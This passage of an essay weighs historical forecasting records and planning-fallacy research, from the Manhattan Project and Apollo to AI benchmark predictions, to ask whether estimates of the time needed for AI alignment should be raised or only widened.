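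These pessimists mostly judged the methods they knew about quite well, but then somebody found a better one. This is a reason to be uncertain about how long any problem that needs insight will take, since someone could find the missing idea next year or next century.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent forecasts about AI are easier to grade because many predict test scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022 and about 50 per cent by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3 per cent in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast.

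A year later the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and AI experts how likely AI was to achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance and the AI experts 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

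When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians, in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones to resist AI for several years at least. Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best score on it was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected many faulty problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections can't plausibly explain such a large difference.

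Other AI forecasts have been too fast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists in large numbers, although AI can match them at some tasks. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. By that September AI may have been writing that much for some teams at Anthropic, but not across the software industry.

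Progress on mathematics was much faster than Steinhardt's forecasters expected, but progress was slower than they expected on robustness, meaning how well an image classifier resists tiny changes designed to fool it. Robustness is closer to what alignment researchers want, so fast progress on tests of ability doesn't by itself justify a short estimate for alignment.

### Was the science already known?

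Apollo and the Human Genome Project seem to have finished on time because they started with most of the science they needed. This explanation fits the Manhattan Project less well, since its scientists had to invent the implosion method along the way and still finished on time.

Known science doesn't guarantee that a project will finish on time either. Self-driving cars and ITER's cooling pipes needed no new physics, but both were delayed. The United States already had reactors and aircraft when it tried to build a nuclear-powered bomber, yet it spent about fifteen years and $1 billion on the programme before Kennedy cancelled it in 1961.

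It seems to have mattered more whether the planners could work around what they didn't know. Groves could build several kinds of plant and keep a uranium bomb in reserve while the plutonium design was in trouble. Webb had two spare years in his schedule. The genome scientists could leave the hardest 8 per cent of the sequence for later without spoiling the rest. A robot taxi company has to handle rare driving situations from the start.

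The projects also had different standards of success. Kennedy asked for one safe landing and return, which Apollo had already achieved when Apollo 13 failed in 1970, while a taxi service has to succeed millions of times. This account fits the cases well, but it is easy to find an explanation that fits a handful of projects once their outcomes are known.

### How fame distorts the average

Suppose that of a hundred finished research projects, eighty ordinary ones had an overrun ratio of 1.3, fifteen disasters had a ratio of 4, and five triumphs had a ratio of 0.9. The average for all hundred is about 1.7. If historians write about four of the ordinary projects, ten of the disasters and four of the triumphs, the average of those eighteen is 2.7, even though each figure is correct. A writer who looked only at the triumphs would get 0.9 and could conclude that research usually finishes early.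 Adding Apollo to a list of failures doesn't make the list representative either, because people remember Apollo for its success.

The same problem arises when a writer chooses among the estimates for a single project. The atomic bomb's time ratio is about 1.8 using Bush's forecast of June 1942 and 1.0 using his committee's forecast six months later. Apollo's cost ratio is 3.7 using Low's estimate and 1.3 using Webb's. A writer can therefore present either project as an example of poor or good forecasting without misquoting anyone.

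Famous pessimistic forecasts are an even less representative sample. People quote Wilbur Wright's forecast that people would not fly for fifty years because he was so wrong. Someone who said the same thing in 1850 would have been right, but nobody would have had much reason to write it down.

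## What studies of estimates show about overruns

Historians mostly write about projects that ended in great success or failure. Psychologists and economists can follow every student in a class or every road a government builds, which gives a better idea of how often estimates are too low, and why. Their studies confirm that people often underestimate their own projects, but in many cases the bias disappears or reverses.

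### The textbook committee

Kahneman and Tversky published their 1977 report in a journal in 1979, and most later work on the planning fallacy cites that version. They wrote that scientists and writers notoriously underestimate how long a project will take, even after missing many of their own schedules. They presented this as a familiar observation and did not test it.

Kahneman's favourite example was a group he led in Israel in the 1970s, which was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the group's curriculum expert, how similar groups had done. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's group as slightly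 below average. The group carried on and finished eight years later, but the education ministry never used the book.

If the estimate was two years, the overrun ratio was 4. Fox's own estimate was in the same range as everyone else's. He knew how the other groups had done, so he could have taken an outside view, but he didn't use that information until someone asked. This is one story, told by a man whose theory it supports, so it can't show how common the mistake is.

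### Asking students when they will finish

Buehler, Griffin and Ross reported five studies of university students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). For the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would hand it in, then two more dates, one assuming everything went as well as possible and the other as badly as possible. The next three studies covered everyday jobs, coursework and a computer assignment.

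| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Overrun ratio | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 30% |
| Thesis, if everything went badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 1.1 | 49% |
| Coursework planned for the next week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37% |
| Other jobs planned for the next week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 43% |
| Coursework planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 44% |
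| One-hour computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 29% |

The thesis averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real average delay was longer. The predictions were still useful, since students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77).

The students were probably not just trying to look good. In the second study, the researchers told half of them that they would check the predictions, and this half was just as optimistic as the other. Students in that study were on average 74 per cent sure of finishing their coursework on time, but only 37 per cent did. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay by Yudkowsky, describes a later study in which students gave dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 per cent sure of finishing. Only 13, 19 and 45 per cent finished by those dates.

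### Why past delays don't count

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. The students mostly imagined their plan working. About 71 per cent of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3 per cent were about what might go wrong, and 1 per cent were about problems they had had before.

Most of the students could remember an earlier project that had run late, but they explained it away. Independent raters judged the causes they gave for their own delays to be more temporary and more specific to one project than the causes they gave for a friend's. For example, a student whose computer broke during her last essay can reasonably expect it not to break this time, but she forgets that something else might go wrong. This evidence is limited because the students chose which delay to describe and may have picked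 real exceptions.

More detailed planning can make the bias worse. Yudkowsky's essay describes an experiment in which people who planned exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Those without such a plan expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas.

Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, noticed something similar in an informal exercise. He asked people to play *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around, and to plan a whole solution before making a move. People who got stuck tended to assume something convenient about how the level worked, mainly because their plan required it. Arnold had only a handful of players and no comparison group. One reader pointed out that the game's puzzles are designed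 to have surprising solutions, so first plans should fail more often there than in a game about building bridges, for example. Still, the exercise suggests that plans can go wrong because an assumption seems more likely to planners when they need it, a possibility the student studies didn't test.

The student studies are also limited as evidence about research estimates because they measured when people finished, not how much work they did. The computer assignment took about an hour, so a student who was a day late had almost certainly been busy with something else. Interruptions can likewise make a team miss its expected finishing date even if its estimate of the person-years is accurate.

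### When people overestimate

In their fifth study, Buehler and colleagues asked other students to predict when someone else would finish the computer assignment. The people doing the assignment had predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days. Among the observers, 48 per cent mentioned the person's past record, compared with 2 per cent of those doing the assignment. On average the observers overestimated the time instead of underestimating it, but their predictions were no more accurate.

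The broadest challenge to the planning fallacy is Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's 2012 review, *From Origami to Software Development*, whose results they describe in a later book. Across all the tasks and projects in the review, they found no general tendency to predict too little or too much time. The typical error was 20 to 30 per cent in either direction. For software projects of at least 100 working hours, however, the median overrun was about 20 per cent. They think small laboratory tasks make everyday prediction look more accurate than it is, because little can go wrong in them.

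Part of the apparent tendency to overestimate short jobs and underestimate long ones may be a statistical illusion. Suppose ten people each estimate 100 hours for the same job and, by luck, five take 80 hours and five take 120. A researcher who sorts the jobs by actual time will find that all the "long" ones overran and all the "short" ones finished early, although the job was the same. Sorting by estimated time can create the opposite illusion. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies. All seven that measured size by actual time or cost reported worse underestimates for larger tasks, while those that used the estimate found little or no underestimation of large tasks.

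This may explain why The Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) reports that in companies' own records, programmers usually underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones. Experiments avoid the problem by fixing the size of the task in advance. In one, people who predicted how long they would take to count stacks of paper were more optimistic about the larger stacks. So the effect seems to be real for small tasks, but nobody knows how much of it applies to a project lasting years.

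The way someone asks for an estimate also affects the answer. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which software professionals predicted how much of a project they could finish in a fixed time. Those given 20 hours expected to finish about 20 per cent of it, and those given 100 hours about 50 per cent, so the first group in effect expected to work twice as fast. This is a reason to distrust estimates made by picking a target date, such as 1976 for cancer, and then asking what could be done by then.

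### Lies and lowest bids

A low estimate may also be a lie. When Lillehammer in Norway applied to host the 1994 Winter Olympics, the county put the cost at about €100 million, but the Games cost close to €1 billion. The county would pay little of the bill and get most of the benefits, so it had a strong incentive to estimate low. In a survey of IT professionals, 66 per cent admitted lying about estimates of cost or time. But the sample was small, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen consider the claim that deception is the main cause of low estimates poorly documented.

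Overruns can also occur when estimates are honest and unbiased, through what economists call the winner's curse. Suppose ten painters bid to paint a house, and each would need 100 hours. Their estimates are right on average but vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 20 hours. The lowest of the ten will be about 1.54 standard deviations below the average, or 69 hours. A customer who always picks the lowest bid will therefore see an overrun ratio of about 1.45.

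In a study of 35 software companies that bid for the same project, the 17 that first took part in a preliminary study of what it involved bid about 70 per cent more than the others. A buyer who takes the cheapest offer may therefore be choosing the company that understands the job least, and the same can happen when a funding agency chooses among research proposals. But when Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen hired seven companies to build the same software, the one with by far the lowest estimate (18 per cent of the median) finished on time and did good work.

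These explanations call for different remedies. Seeing past results might help a planner who is honestly too optimistic, but it wouldn't help a dishonest one, who already knows them. If the cause is the winner's curse, the buyer should adjust the winning estimate.

### Flyvbjerg's large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, has collected the best-known data on large projects. In 2002 he and his colleagues published figures for 258 transport projects. After adjusting for inflation, railways cost an average of 45 per cent more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34 per cent more, and roads 20 per cent more. About nine in ten projects exceeded their estimates.

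*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives an average cost overrun of 73 per cent for IT projects. About 18 per cent of the projects overran by at least 50 per cent, and the average overrun in this group was 447 per cent. The other 82 per cent must have come in about 9 per cent under budget on average ((73 − 0.18 × 447) ÷ 0.82 ≈ −9), so the worst cases account for the whole of the average overrun. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The average is a poor guide to a typical project, and a manager who has run ten projects may never have seen one of the very large overruns.

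Critics such as Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui object that Flyvbjerg often measures from an early estimate, made before the design was settled. A road that gains two junctions should cost more. They find much smaller overruns when they measure from the signed contract. They also point out that he has not released all his data, so others can't fully check his results. Flyvbjerg replies that the early estimate is the right one because officials relied on it when they decided to build.

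The size of an overrun can depend heavily on which estimate it is measured against. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that 31 large Norwegian road projects had an average overrun of 0 per cent against the budgets set when work began, but 53 per cent against the earlier estimates that parliament had used to approve them. The 53 per cent figure is the better guide to most research effort estimates, because people usually make them before they know what the work involves.

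### Research and development

Studies of research and development are more relevant here than studies of roads, but they are older and smaller. In 1962 the economists Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer published a study of 12 American weapons programmes. On average, development cost 3.2 times the original estimate but took only 1.36 times as long as estimated. The atomic bomb and the moon landing also cost far more than planned but kept roughly to their schedules, and in both cases the government cared more about the date than the money.

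Commercial laboratories have less freedom to overspend. Around 1970, Edwin Mansfield and colleagues studied projects at two drug companies. The average ratio of actual to estimated cost was about 1.8 at one company and 2.1 at the other. For time, the ratios were about 1.6 and 3. At RAND, Andrew Marshall and William Meckling found in 1959 that early cost estimates for aircraft and missiles were less accurate when the design needed a larger technical advance.

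These ratios are mostly between 1.5 and 3, well below those for the Dartmouth-era AI forecasts. But the companies and armed forces had usually decided that the product was feasible before estimating. Nobody has a comparable set of estimates for problems that still need a basic discovery, partly because scientists working on such problems seldom give a date.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for applying the outside view. In 2004 the consulting firm Arup used it to check the budget for a tram line in Edinburgh. The planners' basic estimate was £255 million.

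1. Choose a reference class. Arup used 46 finished rail projects.
2. Find out how far each one overran, and put them in order. Half had overrun by no more than 40 per cent, and four-fifths by no more than 57 per cent.
3. Decide how much risk of overspending is acceptable. For a 50 per cent risk, the budget should be 255 × 1.40 = £357 million. For a 20 per cent risk, it should be 255 × 1.57 = £400 million.

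The planners' estimate, including their own safety margin, was about £320 million, which was lower than even the less cautious result. The city later merged the line with another one and opened a shortened version in 2014 at a cost of £776 million, including work on a section it had abandoned. The comparison is rough because the project had changed, but the method was right to raise the estimate, though it didn't raise it nearly enough. The forecast allowed a one-in-five chance of going over, so this one case can't refute it.

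The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005 for use alongside traditional methods on non-routine projects, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. Some evidence suggests that it works. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared it with standard forecasting methods on real projects, most of them in construction, and found that it forecast both cost and time most accurately.

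The student experiments are less encouraging. Before predicting when they would finish the computer assignment, some students in the fourth study had to recall how close to the deadline they usually finished. This alone hardly helped. Others also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habit, and describe how that might happen. On average, this group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, so the overall bias was gone. But their average error was still 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who got no such instructions. Some students had become too pessimistic, which offset the optimism of others.

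A person's own past can also be a poor reference class. These students said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but they finished this assignment about four days before, so a forecast based only on their past would have been too pessimistic. The past was an accurate guide in a study of Japanese students that Yudkowsky's essay describes. They expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they usually had with such work. An outside view can correct a general lean towards optimism, but it can't identify which projects will run late unless the reference class closely resembles the project.

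### Predictions about AI

Past AI forecasts are an obvious reference class for new ones. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 257 predictions made since the 1950s and collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to its single most representative year.

"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" found that the most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, with more than a third falling in that range. This was true of both old and recent predictions. The paper found no support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Its most quoted result was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had already failed.

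The comparison with non-experts was based on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, including whether it relied on expert authority. They agreed that this was an error. The paper therefore doesn't show that AI experts know no more than anyone else about dates.

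AI Impacts also found that people working specifically on AGI predicted earlier dates than other AI researchers. This could be because they know more, or because optimists are more likely to choose such work. The group's rough judgement was that this selection of optimists could shift the typical prediction by around two decades, and that people who volunteer a prediction might give dates up to a decade earlier than survey respondents.

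Even without the error, Armstrong and Sotala could have learned little about accuracy, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012. They could mainly compare predictions with one another. The experts disagreed by many decades, so most of them must be badly wrong, but we can't tell which. The popularity of 15 to 25 years suggests that many people choose a date near enough to interest others but far enough away that they won't soon be proved wrong. Someone who did this in 2010 would have named a year between 2025 and 2035, and might still turn out to be right.

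## Whether the record should raise alignment estimates or only widen them

Someone who thinks alignment will take ten years could respond to the record of past estimates by expecting the work to take longer, by expecting a new idea or AI itself to shorten it, or by keeping her best guess but being less sure of it. The table lists the main cases, with ratios for time as of late 2026.

| Promise | Due | Condition | Outcome | Overrun ratio | Main cause |
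|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth group, 1955: a significant advance | Summer 1956 | Ten scientists working together | They never did | None | Participants kept to their own research |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer chess champion | 1967 | The rules allow it | 1997 | About 4 | They underestimated the problem |
| US fusion planners, 1976: a demonstration reactor | 1998 | Funding and adequate results | 30% of the money, no reactor | At least 2.2 | Too little money, difficult plasma |
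| ITER partners, 2006: first operation | About 2016 | Members keep paying | Now planned for 2034 | 2.8 if that date holds | Faulty parts, among others |
| Cancer campaigners, 1969: conquer cancer | 1976 | Money and planning | Most of the money, no general cure | At least 8.6 | Unknown biology |
| Cyc, 1985: a program that learns by itself | About 1995 | None stated | It still can't | At least 4 | Missing ideas |
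| Singularity Institute, 2000: its own AI | 2008 or 2010 | Funding | It built none | At least 2.6 to 3.3 | Untested design |
| Goertzel, 2006: general AI | 2016 | A serious effort | Not by his method | About 2 or more | Untested design, little money |
| Google, 2012: self-driving for ordinary people | 2017 | None | 2020, in one area | 1.6 | Rare situations |
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy | 2017 | None | Owners must still supervise | At least 5.4 | Rare situations |
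| OpenAI, 2023: superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | A fifth of its computing power | Team disbanded, date still open | At least 0.85 | Too early to say |
| Bush's committee, 1942: an atomic bomb | June 1945 | Highest priority | July 1945 | 1.0 | Several methods at once |
| Kennedy, 1961: a moon landing | End of 1969 | Funding | July 1969 | 0.95 | Known physics, spare time |
| Genome project, 1990: the human sequence | 2005 | $3 billion | 2003, with gaps | 0.83 | A countable task |
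| Wilbur Wright, 1901: no flight for fifty years | 1951 | None | 1903 | 0.05 | Better measurements |
| Coulom, 2014: ten years to win at Go | 2024 | None | 2016 | 0.2 | A new method |

In most of the late projects, the planners couldn't list the remaining work or left the hardest part off the list. Funding distinguishes the late projects from the punctual ones much less well, because the cancer campaigners, Cyc and the car companies had plenty of money, as did Apollo, which finished on time. The fusion planners and the Singularity Institute didn't get the funding their estimates assumed, so the ratio of actual to estimated time is little guide to how hard their problems were.

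The late projects were also late for different reasons. The cancer campaigners lacked basic knowledge, ITER's builders had to repair faulty parts, and the car companies had a working product that wasn't reliable enough. Alignment may resemble some of these cases much more than others.

### Reasons to raise an estimate

Research usually runs late, even in samples not chosen for fame. Peck and Scherer's weapons programmes took on average 1.36 times as long as estimated, and projects at the slower of Mansfield's two drug companies took about 3 times as long. Applying those ratios to OpenAI's four years would move the finish from July 2027 to somewhere between late 2028 and mid-2035. But OpenAI's date was a target. If Leike and Sutskever privately expected the work to take six years, the ratios should be applied to six.

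Alignment also seems to lack some of the science it needs. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives an example of a forecast made with the necessary science. In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi was building the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. He had calculated that the pile would become able to sustain a chain reaction between the 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, his team slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. Fermi announced that pulling it out another twelve inches would start the reaction, and it did. He could be this exact because he understood how uranium atoms and neutrons behave. Nobody understands intelligence that well, and alignment researchers can't calculate how much work is left.

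Estimates tend to be too low when the science is missing, because a planner adds up the tasks she knows about and misses others. The same ignorance can also hide a shortcut, as it did for Wilbur Wright. The risk of missed tasks is a better reason to raise an estimate built from a list of tasks than one like Christiano's hundred years, which he based on how long other problems about algorithms had taken. Anthropic's experiments with AI agents also suggest that some alignment work already looks routine.

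The need to eliminate rare failures is another reason to expect delay. Thirteen years passed between DARPA's 2007 street race and Waymo's first driverless service open to the public. A researcher who estimates the time to the first method that works in tests leaves out any similar period that follows. How much time this adds depends on how reliable a system she promised. Amodei asked for an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly, which is a much lower standard than a system that almost never fails.

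### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of a reference class

How much to raise an estimate depends on the reference class. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for years about whether advanced AI has one.

In an October 2005 exchange on a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, wrote that "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive." He thought the outside view had worked for Kahneman's textbook group because other curriculum groups were an obvious class to compare it with. (His own institute had published a date for its AI five years earlier, so he was also rejecting the kind of forecast it had made.)

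Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't need such close similarity. He proposed collecting past predictions of events that people had called unprecedented, then checking how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that anyone choosing this set of predictions already has a good idea of what the data will show. There is also no list of such predictions, so whoever collects them must decide which ones count, and will more easily remember those that suit their argument.

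In 2008 Hanson proposed a reference class of four events after which growth became much faster, namely the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From the gaps between them he concluded that another was perhaps due, and that the world economy would then double every week to month. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called this sort of argument "reference class tennis". Another forum member had put the singularity in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky answered that, if he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life. Each class leads to a different forecast, and nobody had shown that his own was the right one.

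Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for homework, because a student has many past assignments, and the next one resembles them about as closely as they resemble one another. He thought the invention of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI were too different for the one to be a basis for predicting the other.

Hanson replied in the comments that the choice between inside and outside views is a matter of degree. He wanted to compare how reliable each side's concepts had been in past use, and he denied trying to end the discussion. His reply is reasonable, because Yudkowsky's causal arguments relied on quantities nobody had measured, such as how much harder each improvement in intelligence is than the last. Yudkowsky later conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for error.

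Corrections to an alignment estimate also depend on which past projects are used for comparison. Suppose a researcher estimates that her project will take ten years. If it is like a large software project, with a typical overrun of 20 per cent, it will take 12. If it is like the weapons programmes, it will take about 14, and if it is like the work of the slower drug company, 30. The cancer campaign's ratio gives at least 86 years, and Coulom's ratio for Go gives two. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky treats this kind of disagreement as a sign that forecasters are extrapolating too far beyond their data.

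The disagreement among reference classes is a good reason to widen the estimate, since a forecaster who relies on only one class will be overconfident. It is a weaker reason to leave the central estimate unchanged, because studies of ordinary research projects, not chosen for their fame, found that the projects ran late on average, though the studies disagree about how late.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to how people use the term "outside view". He noticed people applying it to extending a trend, deferring to experts or distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. He writes that all these methods can be useful, but most get their good reputation from experiments that tested reference classes instead.

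One of Kokotajlo's examples is someone who thinks things generally take longer than people expect and therefore doubles her estimate. He calls this bias correction. She has chosen the factor of two by intuition, and she may have ignored biases in the other direction. He reserves "analogy" for comparisons with few cases and looser similarities, and most of the comparisons in the table above fit that description. The cancer campaign is therefore a useful warning about missing knowledge, but a poor basis for choosing a multiplier.

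Any multiplier drawn from the table depends heavily on which cases are counted. Among the 14 projects with an informative ratio, the median is at least 2.1. Counting only the nine late projects raises it to at least 2.8, and counting only the five that were on time or early lowers it to 0.83.

### Planners, observers and pessimists

The planning fallacy concerns people's estimates for their own projects. Leike and Sutskever were planning their own work, so there is a good case for raising their four-year estimate. The case is much weaker for raising the hundred years on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, or Lifland's "many years of slowdown", because these writers were mainly judging whether other people would succeed.

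Observers may err in the opposite direction. In the study by Buehler and colleagues, students who predicted when someone else would finish an assignment allowed too much time on average, so doubling their estimates would have made them much less accurate. A one-hour computer assignment is a poor model for alignment, but it shows why the same correction can't suit every estimate.

Pessimists may also have made the correction already. Yudkowsky's institute raised its estimates for twenty years as it discovered more of the problem. Raising them again because early AI researchers were too optimistic would correct for the same error twice. The pessimists' current estimates could still be too low, but anyone who thinks so needs a reason to believe the correction was too small.

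General doubt about an estimate is a reason to widen it but not to raise it. If a forecaster says ten years and a friend asks, "What if you're wrong?", the forecaster should become less sure, but the right answer could be four years or thirty. To justify a later date, the friend would have to point to an error that made the estimate too short, such as a task the forecaster left out.

### Reasons to lower an estimate

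People close to a problem often can't tell that a solution is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. An alignment researcher who sees no way forward may be in the same position, because being stuck feels much the same whether the solution is one year away or fifty.

But a problem would feel just as distant if its solution really were fifty years away. Cancer researchers in 1971 couldn't see a general cure coming, and none came. Sudden successes are a reason to give more weight to early dates, but widening the estimate can do this without lowering its middle. Showing that experts are too pessimistic on average would take a study of many problems they considered distant, including those still unsolved.

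AI could also speed up the work, in which case old overrun ratios may mislead. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about computer chips using the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. For years, American unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. The central bank then tried to use this pattern to reduce unemployment, but employers and workers came to expect the inflation and the pattern changed. Lucas concluded that a pattern may not survive a change in whatever produces it. Yudkowsky argues that human engineers produced the steady improvement of chips, so nobody should expect the same pace from AI engineers who think a million times faster.

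All the overrun ratios in the table come from projects in which people did the research. If AI does most of the work on alignment, those ratios could be far too high. The speed of Anthropic's agents is some evidence that parts of the work will go much faster.

The speed-up would probably be smaller for long experiments and for work that is hard to check. A faster pace is a good reason to lower an estimate in calendar years, but it may not improve the chance of solving alignment before dangerous AI arrives, because AI would also speed up the development of more capable AI. If alignment took five years instead of ten, but dangerous AI also arrived in half the time, researchers would be no better placed to finish first.

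### What widening does to a ten-year estimate

To see the difference between raising and widening an estimate, suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that alignment will take more than ten years and a 90 per cent chance that it will take less than twenty.

A lognormal distribution suits this kind of estimate because it treats errors as ratios. Taking twice as long as the median is as likely as taking half as long, and no project can take less than zero time. A number called sigma sets the width. With the forecaster's sigma of 0.54, there is about a two-thirds chance that the work takes between 5.8 and 17 years. With a sigma of 1.0, that range is 3.7 to 27 years.

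The chance of finishing within t years, when the median is m, is

Φ((ln t − ln m) ÷ sigma)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a deadline of five years, ln 5 − ln 10 is −0.69. Dividing by 0.54 gives −1.28, and 10 per cent of the curve lies below that point.

| Estimate | Median | Mean | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
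|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (sigma 0.54) | 10 years | 11.6 years | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Widened only (sigma 1.0) | 10 years | 16.5 years | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| Median doubled only | 20 years | 23.1 years | 0.5% | 10% | 50% |
| Both | 20 years | 33.0 years | 8% | 24% | 50% |

Widening an estimate raises the chance of meeting a deadline earlier than the median and lowers the chance of meeting a later one. The chance of solving alignment within five years rises from 10 to 24 per cent without any progress in research, while the chance of solving it within twenty years falls from 90 to 76 per cent. The chance of solving it within ten years, the median, stays at 50 per cent.

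For a five-year deadline, doubling the median estimate and widening the range around it almost cancel out. The forecaster who does both gives an 8 per cent chance of meeting the deadline, close to the 10 per cent she started with. If she doubles the median but stays just as confident, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent, which is close to certainty of failure. The record hardly supports that, because it includes people who were confident that a problem would take decades and saw it solved in two years.

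Widening the estimate also raises its mean, from 11.6 to 16.5 years, because the research can finish many years later than the median but only a few years earlier. A charity that pays for the research every year until it is finished should expect to spend over 40 per cent more, even though its median estimate hasn't changed. The average overrun ratio can therefore be high even when the median estimate is right.

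A sigma of 1.0 is only an illustration, but it is possible to ask what it assumes. Suppose the forecaster multiplies her estimate by an overrun ratio that she is also unsure about. If the two errors are independent, the squares of their sigmas add up:

0.54² + 0.84² ≈ 1.0²

So she gives the overrun ratio a sigma of 0.84. If she thinks a typical ratio is 1.5, she expects about two-thirds of projects to have ratios between 0.65 and 3.5. That range includes the average delays in the studies of weapons and drugs and leaves some room for both early breakthroughs and projects like Cyc.

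For a team estimating its own research, the evidence seems to best support raising the median modestly and widening the range a lot. A ratio of 1.5 moves the median from 10 years to 15, with a 14 per cent chance of finishing within five years and a 61 per cent chance of finishing within twenty. There is much less reason to move the median when the estimate comes from an outside observer or a committed pessimist, but widening the range still makes sense unless it is already very wide.

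### If AI is late too

Most of the failed forecasts about AI were about building it, and delays in building it give alignment researchers more time. If Simon and Newell's predictions about thinking machines had come true on schedule, nobody would have had time to study how to control the machines. People who use the record to predict delays in alignment should therefore also consider similar delays in the AI that makes alignment urgent.

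Suppose alignment has a median of ten years with a sigma of 1.0, dangerous AI has a median of five years with a sigma of 0.54, and the two are independent. Alignment then has a 27 per cent chance of being finished first. Doubling both medians leaves that chance unchanged, because it depends on the ratio between the medians. Doubling only alignment's median lowers the chance to 11 per cent, and doubling only the median for dangerous AI raises it to 50 per cent.

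Delays in the two kinds of research probably share some causes. Both need new ideas, skilled people and a great deal of computing power, so a shortage of chips would slow both. Shared delays make it less likely that alignment, the slower of the two, finishes first. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two times, the chance drops from 27 to 21 per cent.

Other causes of delay may mostly affect alignment. A robot taxi company can't sell rides until its cars handle rare situations, but an AI can be dangerous before it is reliable. A swarm of agents attacking computer networks can do great harm by succeeding once in thousands of attempts, whereas safeguards have to work nearly every time. Progress in capabilities is also easier to measure, so AI developers usually find out sooner than alignment researchers when a method doesn't work.

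The value of extra time also depends on why AI is late. If today's methods improve more slowly than expected, researchers get more years to study systems much like the ones they will have to control. If AI is late because it needs a completely new design, some of the earlier work may be useless. In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed safeguards for an AI that programmers would write by hand, and twenty years later they were still of little use for neural networks.

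AI progress since 2024 makes it less reasonable to count on a long delay. AI systems have passed hard mathematics tests much sooner than many forecasters expected. Someone who had doubled the time in every forecast because of Simon and Newell's record would have been even further off.

Some forecasts about real-world use of AI have been too optimistic, including Hinton's for radiology and Amodei's for software. AI could still take longer to become dangerous than its test scores suggest, which is some reassurance. But an AI could attack computer systems without hospitals or businesses adopting it first.

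Some of the latest delays were deliberate, but they may have gained very little time. If Lifland's group is roughly right about the effect of a postponement like Anthropic's, companies would have to hold back far more than they have so far to give alignment researchers even one extra year.
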